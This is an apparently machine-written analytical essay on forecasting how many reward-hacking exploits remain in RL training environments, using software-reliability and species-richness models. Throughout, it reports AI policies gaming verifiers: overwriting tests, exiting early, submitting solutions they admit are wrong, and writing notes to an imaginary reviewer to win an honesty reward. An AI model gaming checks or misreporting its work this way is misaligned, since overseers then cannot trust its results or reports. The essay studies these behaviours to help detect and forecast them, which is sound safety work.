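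EleutherAI's coding record is almost the reverse of SocioHack's, with many known exploits and very little discovery. EleutherAI built a separate exploitable verifier for each of 26 exploit types, put hints in the problem descriptions, and trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, under many settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In an example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were honest but wrong solutions that passed weak tests.

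A discovery curve from these runs would have been nearly flat from the start, even though the environment was full of exploits. The researchers switched to fine-tuning, training models directly on examples of 13 of the exploit types. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B then succeeded on about 35% of problems with the other 13 types. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Both models faced the same exploits, so this difference came from the models themselves.

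*Maco-RL* measures how heavily a policy used leaked solutions before the developers deleted them. In one early run, 12.33% of rollouts on tasks to build software features relied on leaked copies, as did 42.84% of the rollouts that earned reward. The copies were in build folders, duplicated source code, packaged archives and software caches. A team could log these as one exploit or as four, one for each location. The curve also depends on when the policy uses each location. A policy that turns to the caches only after someone deletes the build folder produces a different curve from one that uses all four locations from the start.

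*Maco-RL* tracks a policy's new discoveries during training, though these are solutions to tasks and not exploits. At the start, 2,559 feature-building tasks had gone unsolved in all eight screening attempts. When tasks were sampled uniformly, the policy solved 8, 7, 5, 6 and 7 of these 2,559 for the first time in successive blocks of five training steps. Under a second scheme, which gave the unsolved tasks a fixed quarter of the attempts, the counts were 1, 1, 4, 5 and 4.

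As an exercise, fitting the Goel–Okumoto model to the first series gives a pool of about 160 tasks, a sixteenth of the 2,559 unsolved. But the slowdown is so slight that, by Laplace's trend test, a team should ignore the estimate. The second series speeds up, so the model gives no finite estimate for it. The developers suggest that practice on half-mastered tasks may help the policy solve new ones. If exploits behave the same way, discoveries could speed up while the pool shrinks. However, some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible, and solving a task honestly is a different skill from cheating on it.

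### When exploits outpace repairs

*SimHack* cites reports that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace developers' ability to filter or fix them. The source, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), describes a more specific problem than a continuing flow of discoveries. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on every flagged environment, and reward hacks and misconfigurations started to outpace repairs.

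In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and let them back in only after they were fixed.

A backlog like this can grow even if the policy gets no better at cheating. Suppose every new environment arrives with two exploits and reviewers can fix 100 exploits a month. At 50 environments a month they keep up, and at 100 they fall behind by 100 exploits a month. Anthropic's statement therefore mostly describes a growing pool of environments, and we can't tell from it whether the flow of exploits from any single environment was rising, steady or falling. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic adds that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. This suggests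 that the policy does play a part, but it is a general judgment, not a measured rate.

The August account also describes two problems that would complicate a discovery log. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. And in February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. After such a rollback, the exploits found in the discarded days still belong in the log because the team knows about them, but the search resumes from an older policy that lacks what was learned in those days.

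### What a usable log would contain

Rerunning SocioHack's long experiments might be the quickest way to get suitable data, since Liu and colleagues have released the environments. They are withholding the individual strategies, which could serve as instructions for abusing real rules, but fitting a growth model requires only the iteration in which each mechanism first appeared. The whole run would need one counting rule, and a plan that uses several mechanisms would count under each of them. Several runs per environment would show how much the curve varies by chance.

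For a production environment, the log would need more:

- the number of rollouts on each task, including those without any reward hack;
- the first use of each exploit and the date someone noticed it, along with the share of rollouts that reviewers examined;
- the dates of patches and new tasks, and which exploits each patch was meant to close;
- the version of the policy behind each rollout, with any rollbacks marked.

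Training systems can record most of this automatically. Deciding whether each reward hack uses a new method takes the most work. A SocioHack run of 100 iterations produces about 600 plans, which a few people could read in a week or two. A production run can produce millions of rollouts, so a team would have to rely on an automated classifier and keep it unchanged for the whole run.

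## How does training change the chance that an exploit is found?

A discovery log shows when a policy first used each exploit, but it doesn't explain why one took 10 training steps and another took 400. That depends on how likely a single rollout is to produce each exploit. Let pᵢ(t) be this chance for exploit i at training step t, averaged over the tasks in that step. If each step uses r rollouts, the per-exploit discovery rate is

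φᵢ(t) = r × pᵢ(t)

and the probability that the policy has found the exploit by step T is approximately

1 − exp(−r[pᵢ(1) + pᵢ(2) + … + pᵢ(T)])

A frozen policy, which gets no further training, has a constant pᵢ as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. The sum in brackets is then T × pᵢ, which gives the exponential curve in Miller's general model. If the policy is still training, each update can raise or lower pᵢ.

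Training can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to find an exploit. As an invented example, suppose each step has 256 rollouts and the chance of finding the exploit, pᵢ, starts at one in a million per rollout. A frozen policy would need about 2,700 steps to have an even chance of finding it. If training doubled pᵢ every 20 steps, the policy would need about 130.

Reward can't reinforce an exploit until the policy has used it. Before then, pᵢ changes only as a side effect of what the policy learns from other rollouts. Most experiments on reward hacking cover the period after the first use, whereas a discovery curve records when that first use happened.

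Training can move pᵢ in at least four ways, and each conflicts with a different assumption of the classical models:

| What training does | Effect on pᵢ | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the policy more skilled | Rises for exploits that used to be too difficult | The pool is fixed |
| Reinforces a related hack | Rises for similar exploits | Discoveries are independent |
| Concentrates the policy on one profitable exploit | Falls for the others | Repairs are immediate |
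| Redirects the policy after a patch | Rises for exploits that are still open | A repair affects only the fault it removes |

All four also break stationarity, because pᵢ now depends on t.

### Greater skill

A policy that can't navigate a code repository is very unlikely to overwrite the test files in it. As the policy improves, exploits like this become *reachable*, meaning that the policy has a realistic chance of producing them. The total that a growth model estimates can include only reachable exploits, so training increases that total.

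The clearest evidence that a model's skill affects whether it finds an exploit comes from Rajan's audit, first published in June 2026 and revised in November. Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong solutions that passed the tests on 22.4% of the 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%.

Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs, and on 35 different tasks in all. It succeeded on 29 tasks in at least two runs, so it must have succeeded on 21 in all three, eight in exactly two and six in only one. Each run missed about a fifth of the 35 tasks. Repeating the search with Sonnet 5.5 raised the total from 28 tasks to 35, a smaller gain than the increase from 11 to 28 when Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 4. However, Rajan reports only one run for Sonnet 4, so more attempts might have closed part of the gap.

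The rates are probably higher than a policy in training would achieve, because both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix and a policy would not. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. Some of the "wrong" solutions may also be harmless variations. If we count only solutions that fail on a case the task description mentions, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, which is still more than twice as high. The tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 code repositories.

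The bigger limitation is that neither model was being trained while it attacked. The two models also differ in many ways besides skill, and Rajan explicitly asked both to cheat, whereas a policy in training has to come across the exploit while trying to earn reward.

Comparing two related models comes closer to showing the effect of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, cites results for DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version of V3 trained further with reinforcement learning. On tasks where the models could use tools, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive evidence about one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale. The figures measure how often the models used exploits, so R1-Zero may have used the same few more often without finding new ones.

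More skill can also make a policy less likely to cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on long tasks and compares their scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden ones. The gap tends to be smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest have one. Stronger models are better at working out what the tests are meant to check, so they depend less on solutions that fit only the visible cases.

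Greater skill therefore has two opposing effects on pᵢ. It raises pᵢ by making difficult exploits possible, but lowers it by making honest solutions easier, because a policy that can earn full reward honestly is less likely to find a shortcut by chance. Rajan's audit measured only the first effect, because its attackers had no reason to solve the tasks honestly.

### Reinforcement of related hacks

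If reward for one exploit also makes similar exploits more likely, discoveries will come in bursts. EleutherAI came close to measuring this in the fine-tuning experiment behind its *reward hacking indicators*. It trained GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available language model, on examples of 14 types of exploit and tested successive checkpoints on types absent from the training data. The model exploited these new problems in about 0.03% of attempts at the first checkpoint and 61% at the last.

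This is the closest thing to a published record of pᵢ(t) for exploits that training never directly rewarded. But it probably overstates the effect in an ordinary run, because the model learned from worked examples of exploits instead of from rewards, and each test problem included a hint about its weakness.

Other studies found similar effects. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat in a small arithmetic environment also cheated on two separate sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which training on low-stakes hacks led to new kinds of reward hacking.

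The side effects of training can be hard to predict. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a small language model received hidden reward for using a chosen word. When the word was "Tuesday" and the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, nine other words that the researchers tracked each changed in frequency by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The researchers suggest that the model had moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits more naturally. Rewarding "copper", which already suited a forest story, had almost no effect on other words.

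Exploits could be connected in a similar way. Learning to read the test files may lead a policy to overwrite them, but it may also make the policy less likely to try an exploit that doesn't involve looking around. The independence assumption rules out both effects.

### Concentration on one profitable exploit

The probabilities of everything a policy might do in a rollout add up to one, so if one exploit becomes more common, other behaviour must become rarer. Suppose one exploit grows from 1% to 65% of rollouts and all other behaviours stay in the same proportion to each other. The chance of producing any other exploit then falls to about a third of what it was. If the exploit grows to 98% of rollouts, that chance falls to about a fiftieth of its original value.

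The usual training method also reinforces a second exploit much less than the first. Many of the experiments in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several rollouts for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how much the update raises or lowers that rollout's probability.

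Suppose a group has 16 rollouts and each earns either full reward or nothing. If one rollout finds an exploit and the rest fail, its advantage is 3.9. If 14 rollouts earn full reward through an old exploit, one earns it through a new exploit, and one fails, the new exploit's advantage is only 0.26, a fifteenth as much. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, and the group does not push the policy toward either exploit.

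Prime Intellect saw the last stage of this in its runs with the hidden word "silver". The variation in hidden reward within a group peaked around when half the responses contained the word, then fell towards zero as the word spread to nearly all of them.

A model can also settle on an exploit without any update to its weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games and the answer hidden where they could find it. The models often needed several games to find the answer, but a model that had used it once almost always did so again. A hundred rollouts that share a memory like this involve much less searching than a hundred separate attempts.

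Ignoring repeat failures, Farr's remedy for late repairs, is not enough during training. Each repeat use of an unfixed exploit trains the policy to use it again, which slows the search for other exploits even if many remain.

### Redirection after a patch

In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a repair lowers the overall discovery rate by φ and leaves the other faults unchanged. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested what happens to a policy when its preferred exploit is no longer available.

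In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on programming problems with GRPO. The verifier had three known weaknesses. A program could define an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests ran, or plant a configuration file that changed how the tests behaved. A second, complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, showed which solutions really worked.

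Beigi and colleagues trained a policy for about 180 steps, by which point about 40% of its rollouts were reward hacks. They then copied the policy and continued training the copies under different rewards. In three of the copies, they patched two of the three exploits and left the other open. Sixty steps later, the open exploit accounted for 85% to 91% of the hacks in each of these copies and appeared in 49% to 61% of all rollouts. Without patches, hacking levelled off at about 65% of rollouts. Patching two of the three exploits therefore did little to reduce hacking, because the policy moved to the third.

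Another copy received reward from the complete tests, which none of the three exploits could fool. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues restored the original, flawed verifier. Hacking rose back above 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A team that closes an exploit in one environment and later adds another environment with the same weakness should expect the policy to find it much sooner than an untrained policy would.

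This experiment followed three planted exploits, so it can't show whether a policy that has lost all of them will find a fourth. SocioHack is better evidence because its policy kept finding loopholes after each patch, although many may have been variations on old ones.

A policy's behavior after a patch also depends on how much reward it can earn honestly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes runs in which models hacked, switched to honest solutions, and then went back to hacking. When the researchers replaced the hardest problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, kept solving problems honestly until the end of the run. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems correctly, still went back to hacking. The more tightly the researchers limited the number of correct rollouts that could influence each update, the sooner both models returned to hacking. The chance that a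 model uses an exploit can therefore fall and rise again even though the exploit hasn't changed.

A patch can speed up hacking if it makes the real task harder. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which prohibited the hidden word "silver". The model took up the hack more readily than before. The rule also excluded so many other words that the model could no longer improve much on the visible task, but it could still earn the hidden reward.

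### The first use and the onset

Several studies try to explain or predict the *onset* of hacking, the training step at which it passes a stated share of rollouts. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. An exploit enters a discovery log much earlier. With 256 rollouts per step, a policy will use an exploit about once per step when pᵢ is 0.4%, and pᵢ must then grow more than a hundredfold before onset.

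A policy that already hacks fairly often might reach onset first, and Prime Intellect found this pattern when it rewarded different words in the forest stories. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and took 11 steps to reach half of them. "Midnight" began at 1.6% and took 18 steps, and "copper" began at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" began at 0.16% and was at 47.7% when training stopped after 100 steps. Prime Intellect concludes that reinforcement learning can amplify a hack however rare it is.

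That conclusion goes beyond the data. Every reported starting rate corresponds to a whole number of stories out of 640, so "Tuesday" probably appeared in a single story before training. Each run had about 12,800 rollouts, so a hack with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would have had only a 1.3% chance of appearing in a run, unless side effects made it more likely. The experiment shows that training can amplify a rare hack after the policy has used it, but it provides little evidence about hacks too rare to appear in the run.

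*SimHack* also finds that the initial hacking rate by itself is a poor predictor of when onset occurs. Its 325 runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In most runs, the models could replace the verifier's tests with their own. In the rest, they could hard-code answers to the example cases. Some policies with a higher initial hacking rate reached onset later than policies with a lower one. The same starting policy could also reach onset at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the problems.

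The two findings are compatible because Prime Intellect changed only the word. When it instead kept the word fixed and varied the difficulty or scoring of the visible task, the time to reach half of the responses ranged from 38 to 77 steps.

To predict onset, SimHack simulates training without running the language model. For each problem, it starts with the shares of rollouts that are correct, hacks, or neither, measured before training. It then repeats two operations. First, it draws a batch of rollouts at random according to the current shares. Second, it uses the rewards from that batch to change the shares for every problem. Leaving out some smoothing, the update is

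Δ(new) = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

Here Δ measures how far training has shifted a problem's log-odds of hacking, relative to rollouts that are neither correct nor hacks. A similar equation applies to correct rollouts. η is the learning rate, and A and b depend on the latest batch, with each rollout weighted by its advantage. The A term strengthens or weakens the existing shift. The b term adds a new shift, even for problems on which the policy has never hacked, so hacking on one problem can spread to others. The simulator estimates the strength of these connections from a few real training runs.

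After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, SimHack predicted the larger model's median onset under eight new combinations of training settings, with an average error of 11.3%. Running the real training five times gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies by chance between identical runs. One of the eight combinations had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the study counts such runs as reaching it at the final step. Without that combination, SimHack's average error was 12.9%.

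The simulations also agree with some simple intuitions about φᵢ. More rollouts per problem tended to make onset earlier, since they give the policy more chances to produce a rare hack and be rewarded for it. Training on easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders. SimHack suggests that by the time training reaches the difficult problems, correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. In real runs, the problem orders the simulator recommended delayed onset by an average of 96.6%.

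None of this predicts new exploits. SimHack puts every hack in one category, gives that category a small positive probability from the start, and has to learn from runs in which the policy already uses the loophole. A discovery curve would need a separate pᵢ for each exploit, including those that nobody has thought of and that appear in no earlier run.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how far apart first use and onset can be. In their environment, called CHERRL, one language model judges the quality of each response and a second adds a bonus if the response has some irrelevant feature, such as praise of itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and the other about healthcare, with four possible features for each. They placed onset where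 the gap between the total reward and the quality score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature, had both passed set thresholds. Six of the eight runs reached it:

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
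| Healthcare | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Healthcare | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Healthcare | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that it was more common in good ones. Within each set of tasks, features with higher ratios reached onset earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding good work also reinforces features that often accompany it. If so, ordinary training can raise pᵢ for an exploit even when the flaw in the verifier contributes nothing. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

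They call the time to onset a measure of how "discoverable" a feature is. But the odds ratios in the table are finite and above zero, so the feature must have appeared in both good and bad responses within the first 60 steps. A strict discovery log would therefore record self-praise on the instruction tasks before step 60, more than 400 steps before onset.

How fast a policy takes up an exploit after onset depends partly on how hard the exploit is to carry out. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three features but only 66% for the special format. The format also spread much more slowly in training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus.

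Beigi and colleagues studied the period between first use and onset. At regular checkpoints, they showed the policy a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited verifier would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Scores on the three questions passed a set threshold at steps 27, 47 and 103 respectively. Hacking stayed above 25% of rollouts only from step 164. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, those with high scores on all three questions averaged 37% hacks 20 steps later.

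These questions could give a team an early warning of onset, but they test whether a policy can recognise an exploit that someone shows it, not how likely it is to produce one. In a sample trace from the same study, the policy submitted the object that equals anything at step 40 and described the solution as correct, well before the score for explaining exploits passed its threshold. By step 140, it acknowledged that the solution did not do the task and submitted it anyway.

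Early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment looked accidental too. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of successful exploits came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, the share had fallen to 16.7%. The first exploit in a discovery log may therefore be an accident, and later ones the result of deliberate search. If so, the early rate of discovery is a poor predictor of the later rate.

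### Sudden changes with capability

If pᵢ rose smoothly, a team might be able to track its growth and adjust the forecast, but the early evidence was discouraging. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small reinforcement learning agents in four simulated environments with nine deliberately flawed rewards. Larger models did worse on the true objective in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five, the decline came suddenly at a particular model size.

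Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes to control a car joining a busy highway. The models earned reward for high average speed, although the real goal was short journeys. Smaller models slowed the traffic slightly and merged. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the passenger stuck. Pan and colleagues concluded that following visible trends is not enough to catch every case of reward hacking. Most of their comparisons were between separately trained models of different sizes, but in an Atari game they varied the length of training. In that game, the true score rose with the reward at first and then fell.

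Later results for language models are mixed. Beigi and colleagues repeated their training with smaller versions of Qwen2.5, and the final hacking rate was 8% with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% with 7 billion and 65% with 14 billion. They describe this as a threshold, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise. All the models also had the same amount of training, so the smallest might have started hacking with more. SimHack's rules carried over from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to one nearly seven times as large, which suggests that simple loopholes, at least, need not have a sharp threshold in that range.

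Sudden changes within a single run affect forecasts made during training, and EleutherAI's checkpoints are the closest evidence available on such changes. Four of the more complicated exploit types, covering 62 problems, did not appear at any of the first three checkpoints, despite nearly 4,000 attempts at those problems each time. An audit at checkpoint 15 would have recorded none of the four. They succeeded in about 0.1% of attempts at checkpoint 25, 4% at checkpoint 44, and 44% at the last checkpoint.

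## Can a fit tell an exhausted environment from one whose exploits are still out of reach?

A fit to the discovery log alone can't distinguish the two cases. An exploit that the policy cannot yet produce doesn't appear in the log, so the estimate of the pool omits it. Training can also make the policy faster at finding exploits already within its reach, which tends to raise the estimate. Two invented examples show these effects separately, using expected counts rounded to whole numbers.

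### Twenty exploits out of reach

A pool of 32 exploits would produce the earlier log of 16, 8, 4 and 2 discoveries if each block of rollouts had a 50% chance of revealing any given undiscovered exploit. A Goel–Okumoto fit to that log estimates that two remain. If the environment also contained 20 exploits requiring a skill the policy won't acquire until the fifth block, the log and the estimate would be the same, but 22 exploits would remain undiscovered.

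We can't detect the other 20 exploits from the likelihood. Each exploit that stays undiscovered for four blocks multiplies the likelihood by the probability of that happening, which is 1/16 for an exploit within reach but exactly 1 for an exploit that the policy can't produce. The likelihood is therefore the same for any number of exploits that the policy can't produce, whether 20 or 2,000.

Switching models doesn't help. Goel–Okumoto passes through all four counts, so no other model can fit them better. Musa–Okumoto, which allows for exploits that are hard to find, forecasts about eight discoveries in the next four blocks. If the 20 exploits come into reach at the start of block five and are then as easy to find as the others, the policy will find about 21 in those four blocks. Musa–Okumoto comes closer to that than Goel–Okumoto does, but it would forecast the same eight if the environment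 were nearly exhausted.

More data from the same policy makes the fit more misleading, because the interval narrows around a total that is too low for the environment. Suppose the team freezes the policy after block four and runs six more blocks, finding one exploit in block five, one in block six and none after that. The approximate 95% interval for the Jelinski–Moranda estimate shrinks from 30–38 to just 32. The frozen policy can reach only 32 exploits, but the environment has 52.

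If training continues instead, the fifth block reveals about 11 exploits, whereas the Goel–Okumoto model forecast one. Refitting the model to all five blocks raises the estimated pool from 32 to 65, because the late burst makes the curve straighter. The new estimate implies that 24 exploits remain, but the true number is 11. Exploits therefore make the estimate too low while they are out of reach, and can make it too high once the policy starts finding them.

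Biologists have had the same difficulty with species. *Tracking scientific discovery of avian phylogenetic diversity over 250 years* notes that early taxonomists lacked the tools to tell similar-looking birds apart, while taxonomists today can compare DNA and recorded calls. More years of searching with the old methods would not have added the species they couldn't distinguish to the list.

### A policy that searches faster

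Now suppose that all 32 exploits are within reach from the start and nothing is hidden, but the policy's discovery rate for each exploit doubles in every block:

| Block | Rate per exploit | Chance of finding a given exploit | Undiscovered at the start | New discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 32 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 18% | 29 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 33% | 24 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 55% | 16 | 9 |

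Only seven exploits remain, but Goel–Okumoto gives no finite estimate of the total because the mean discovery time is past the midpoint of the log. Its best fit is a constant rate of about six discoveries per block, or about 25 over the next four blocks, more than three times the number left.

People often infer from a steep discovery curve that much remains to be found, which is reasonable when the searchers' skill changes little. *Adapting mark-recapture methods to estimating accepted species-level diversity* makes this inference from the rapid rise in named land snails, although it warns that extrapolating an upper limit is likely to be futile. In the table, however, the curve rises because the policy is getting faster at searching a pool of exploits that is running out.

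The error can persist even after the last discovery. If the rate keeps doubling, the policy finds six exploits in block five and the last one in block six. Goel–Okumoto then gives a finite estimate of about 182 exploits, with 150 still undiscovered, when none remain. Laplace's trend test would give the team a reason to ignore this estimate, because the average discovery comes only 0.3 standard errors before the midpoint of the observation period.

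A milder increase in speed is more dangerous because the curve looks normal. With rates of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the same pool produces about 11, 8, 6 and 4 discoveries. This log passes the trend test at the usual one-sided 5% level. Goel–Okumoto estimates that 11 exploits remain, but only three do.

One possible remedy is to wait until discoveries slow down. *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* says that models of this kind should ideally use only the part of a curve where discoveries slow, but finds that many curves have no obvious point where the slowdown begins. With the doubling rates, the slowdown begins in block five, when only seven exploits remain, so the team would have few left to forecast by the time it had enough data for a fit.

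### Different histories behind the same curve

The two errors can cancel. Suppose eight more exploits are out of reach in the environment that produced 11, 8, 6 and 4 discoveries. Then 11 exploits remain in total, and the estimate of 11 is correct by accident. The log would be the same whether no exploits were out of reach or 100 were.

Speed and reach can also grow together during the log without making the curve look unusual. Each of these invented histories produces 16, 8, 4 and 2 discoveries:

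| History | Chance of finding a given exploit within reach, by block | Total within reach so far, by block | Left after block four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady search, nothing hidden | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 2 |
| Steady search, 20 out of reach | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 22 |
| Faster search, growing reach | 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% | 27, 29, 30, 31 | 1, plus any still out of reach |

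The expected number of discoveries in a block is

chance of finding a given exploit × undiscovered exploits within reach

For each block, the log records only the product of two unknowns, the chance of discovery and the number of exploits within reach. Four blocks therefore provide four counts for eight unknowns. Many different series of chances can fit those counts, each with its own numbers of exploits coming into reach. The simple models can produce an estimate only because they assume stationarity and a fixed pool, which reduces the eight unknowns to two. Measuring the policy's speed separately and correcting the clock for it would supply the chances, but not the number of exploits still out of reach.

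Some changes in the search do show up in the discovery counts. Miller proves that the expected discovery rate never rises when the tester is fixed and repairs are perfect. Successive counts of 3, 5, 8 and 9 therefore suggest that the search or the pool of exploits has changed, though chance would occasionally produce such a rise. Falling counts such as 16, 8, 4 and 2 don't show that the tester stayed fixed, because a changing tester could also produce them.

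Miller's full condition also requires the decline to slow down over time, with similar requirements for every higher derivative of the rate. His example is the rate 1/(t² + 2t + 2), which falls steadily and looks plausible. But it violates the condition at the fourth derivative, which nobody could detect in a log of 30 exploits.

### What a fixed tester leaves uncertain

Very different collections of fault rates can produce nearly the same early curve even when the tester never changes, as the fits to the invented logs showed. Miller found no sharp boundary between finite and infinite pools of faults in data from a limited period. The Musa–Okumoto model, which assumes an infinite pool, can fit data from Littlewood's finite-pool model better than Littlewood's own model does.

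In *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, Miller (1988) simulated failures over 100 time units at a constant average rate of one every two units. He compared them with the true straight line and a Musa–Okumoto curve. The random scatter in the data was at least as large as the gap between the line and the curve, so both would probably have passed a statistical test. Over the next 100 units, the line predicts 50 more failures and the curve about 27. Miller concluded that narrowing the choice of models requires information besides the failure times.

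Choosing the wrong curve can cause large errors even in short forecasts. Sofer and Miller tested this in a paper reprinted in Miller's *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991). They simulated 16 failure processes 400 times each, with an average of 40 failures per run, and forecast the number of failures over the next period, a quarter as long. When the failures followed a logarithmic curve, like Musa–Okumoto's, forecasts from an exponential curve, like Goel–Okumoto's, averaged 5% to 89% too low. When the failures followed an exponential curve, logarithmic forecasts averaged 12% to 1,921% too high. The 1,921% error came from a process that had almost run out, with 0.12 failures still expected and an average forecast of 2.5.

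A general result from statistics explains why the size of the pool is so hard to estimate. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, consider a sample in which each species, or other class, turns up at its own unknown rate. They assume the researcher knows how many species turned up once, twice and so on, which is more than a discovery log contains. Species with rates close to zero hardly affect those counts, but there could be any number of them, so the data can support a lower limit on the total but not a reliable upper one.

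They prove that if a method always gives a finite upper limit, there are populations for which its interval almost never contains the true total. They also calculate how often a valid upper limit has to be infinite. If audits find 30 of 52 exploits on average, an upper limit with guaranteed 95% coverage must be infinite in at least half of them.

The lower limit is easier to obtain. One simple estimate of it is

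n + n₁²/(2n₂)

where n is the number of species found, n₁ the number seen exactly once and n₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose the team leaves its exploits open and the policy uses each one independently at a steady rate. By the end of the log of 16, 8, 4 and 2, it will have used about six exploits once and eight twice. The formula gives 30 + 36/16, or about 32. As a lower limit for an environment with 52 exploits, 32 is correct, but it does nothing to warn the team about the other 20.

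Estimators that give more than a lower limit can disagree widely. Mao and Lindsay applied several to a sample of 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 different genes. Three existing estimators imply totals of about 4,100, 10,000 and minus 720 genes.

An extra assumption can supply the missing upper limit. *Nonparametric species richness estimation under convexity constraint* (2014) obtains confidence intervals by assuming that the number of times a species turns up follows a convex distribution. The interval is only as trustworthy as that assumption, which can't be checked against data for species that nobody has seen.

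An extremely hard-to-find exploit looks the same in a log as one that is out of reach, but the two affect later discoveries differently. Sofer and Miller show that with a fixed tester the discovery rate can't rise, so the highest possible forecast is a straight line at the current rate. For the log of 16, 8, 4 and 2, this means no more than about two new exploits per block on average, however many are hidden. Training removes that limit, which is how the fifth block could reveal 11.

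### If reach grows smoothly

A team that can't know the total number of exploits might still hope to forecast discoveries over the next few blocks. If exploits come into reach at a steady pace, recent discoveries help estimate that pace.

Suppose the policy starts with 32 exploits within reach, gains four more in each later block, and has a 50% chance per block of finding each one. It will find about 16, 10, 7 and 6 in the first four blocks, and the count will then settle towards four per block. A Goel–Okumoto model fitted to those four counts forecasts just under four discoveries in block five, which is close enough to the true average of nearly five to be useful. But for blocks five to eight combined, it forecasts about 10 discoveries, while the policy will find about 17.

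With a longer record, the team could forecast from the recent discovery rate instead of the model. If it has found about four new exploits per block for ten blocks, it has good reason to expect about four in the eleventh. It still won't know how many remain, or whether the policy is becoming able to find exploits it couldn't before or working through a large supply of hard ones.

The discovery record for human viruses shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. In *Temporal trends in the discovery of human viruses*, Woolhouse, Howey and colleagues (2008) listed 188 virus species known to infect people, by year of discovery. They fitted a model that resembles Goel–Okumoto, with a fixed pool and the same yearly chance of discovery for each virus. They estimated that 117 viruses remained undiscovered (95% interval 38 to 562) and forecast 22 new ones by 2020. Allowing the chance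 to differ between viruses hardly improved the fit. They argued that the forecast was a useful benchmark because the pattern of discovery had not changed dramatically for over 50 years. Even the recent arrival of molecular methods had caused no detectable jump.

But they fitted the model only to data from 1954 onwards, because the pace of discovery had jumped in 1930 and again in 1954. The second jump roughly coincided with the use of tissue culture to detect viruses. A forecaster at the end of 1953 would also have had a long run of fairly steady data, since the list shows 34 discoveries in the previous 24 years. Extending that pace would have predicted another 34 by the end of 1977, but researchers found 84.

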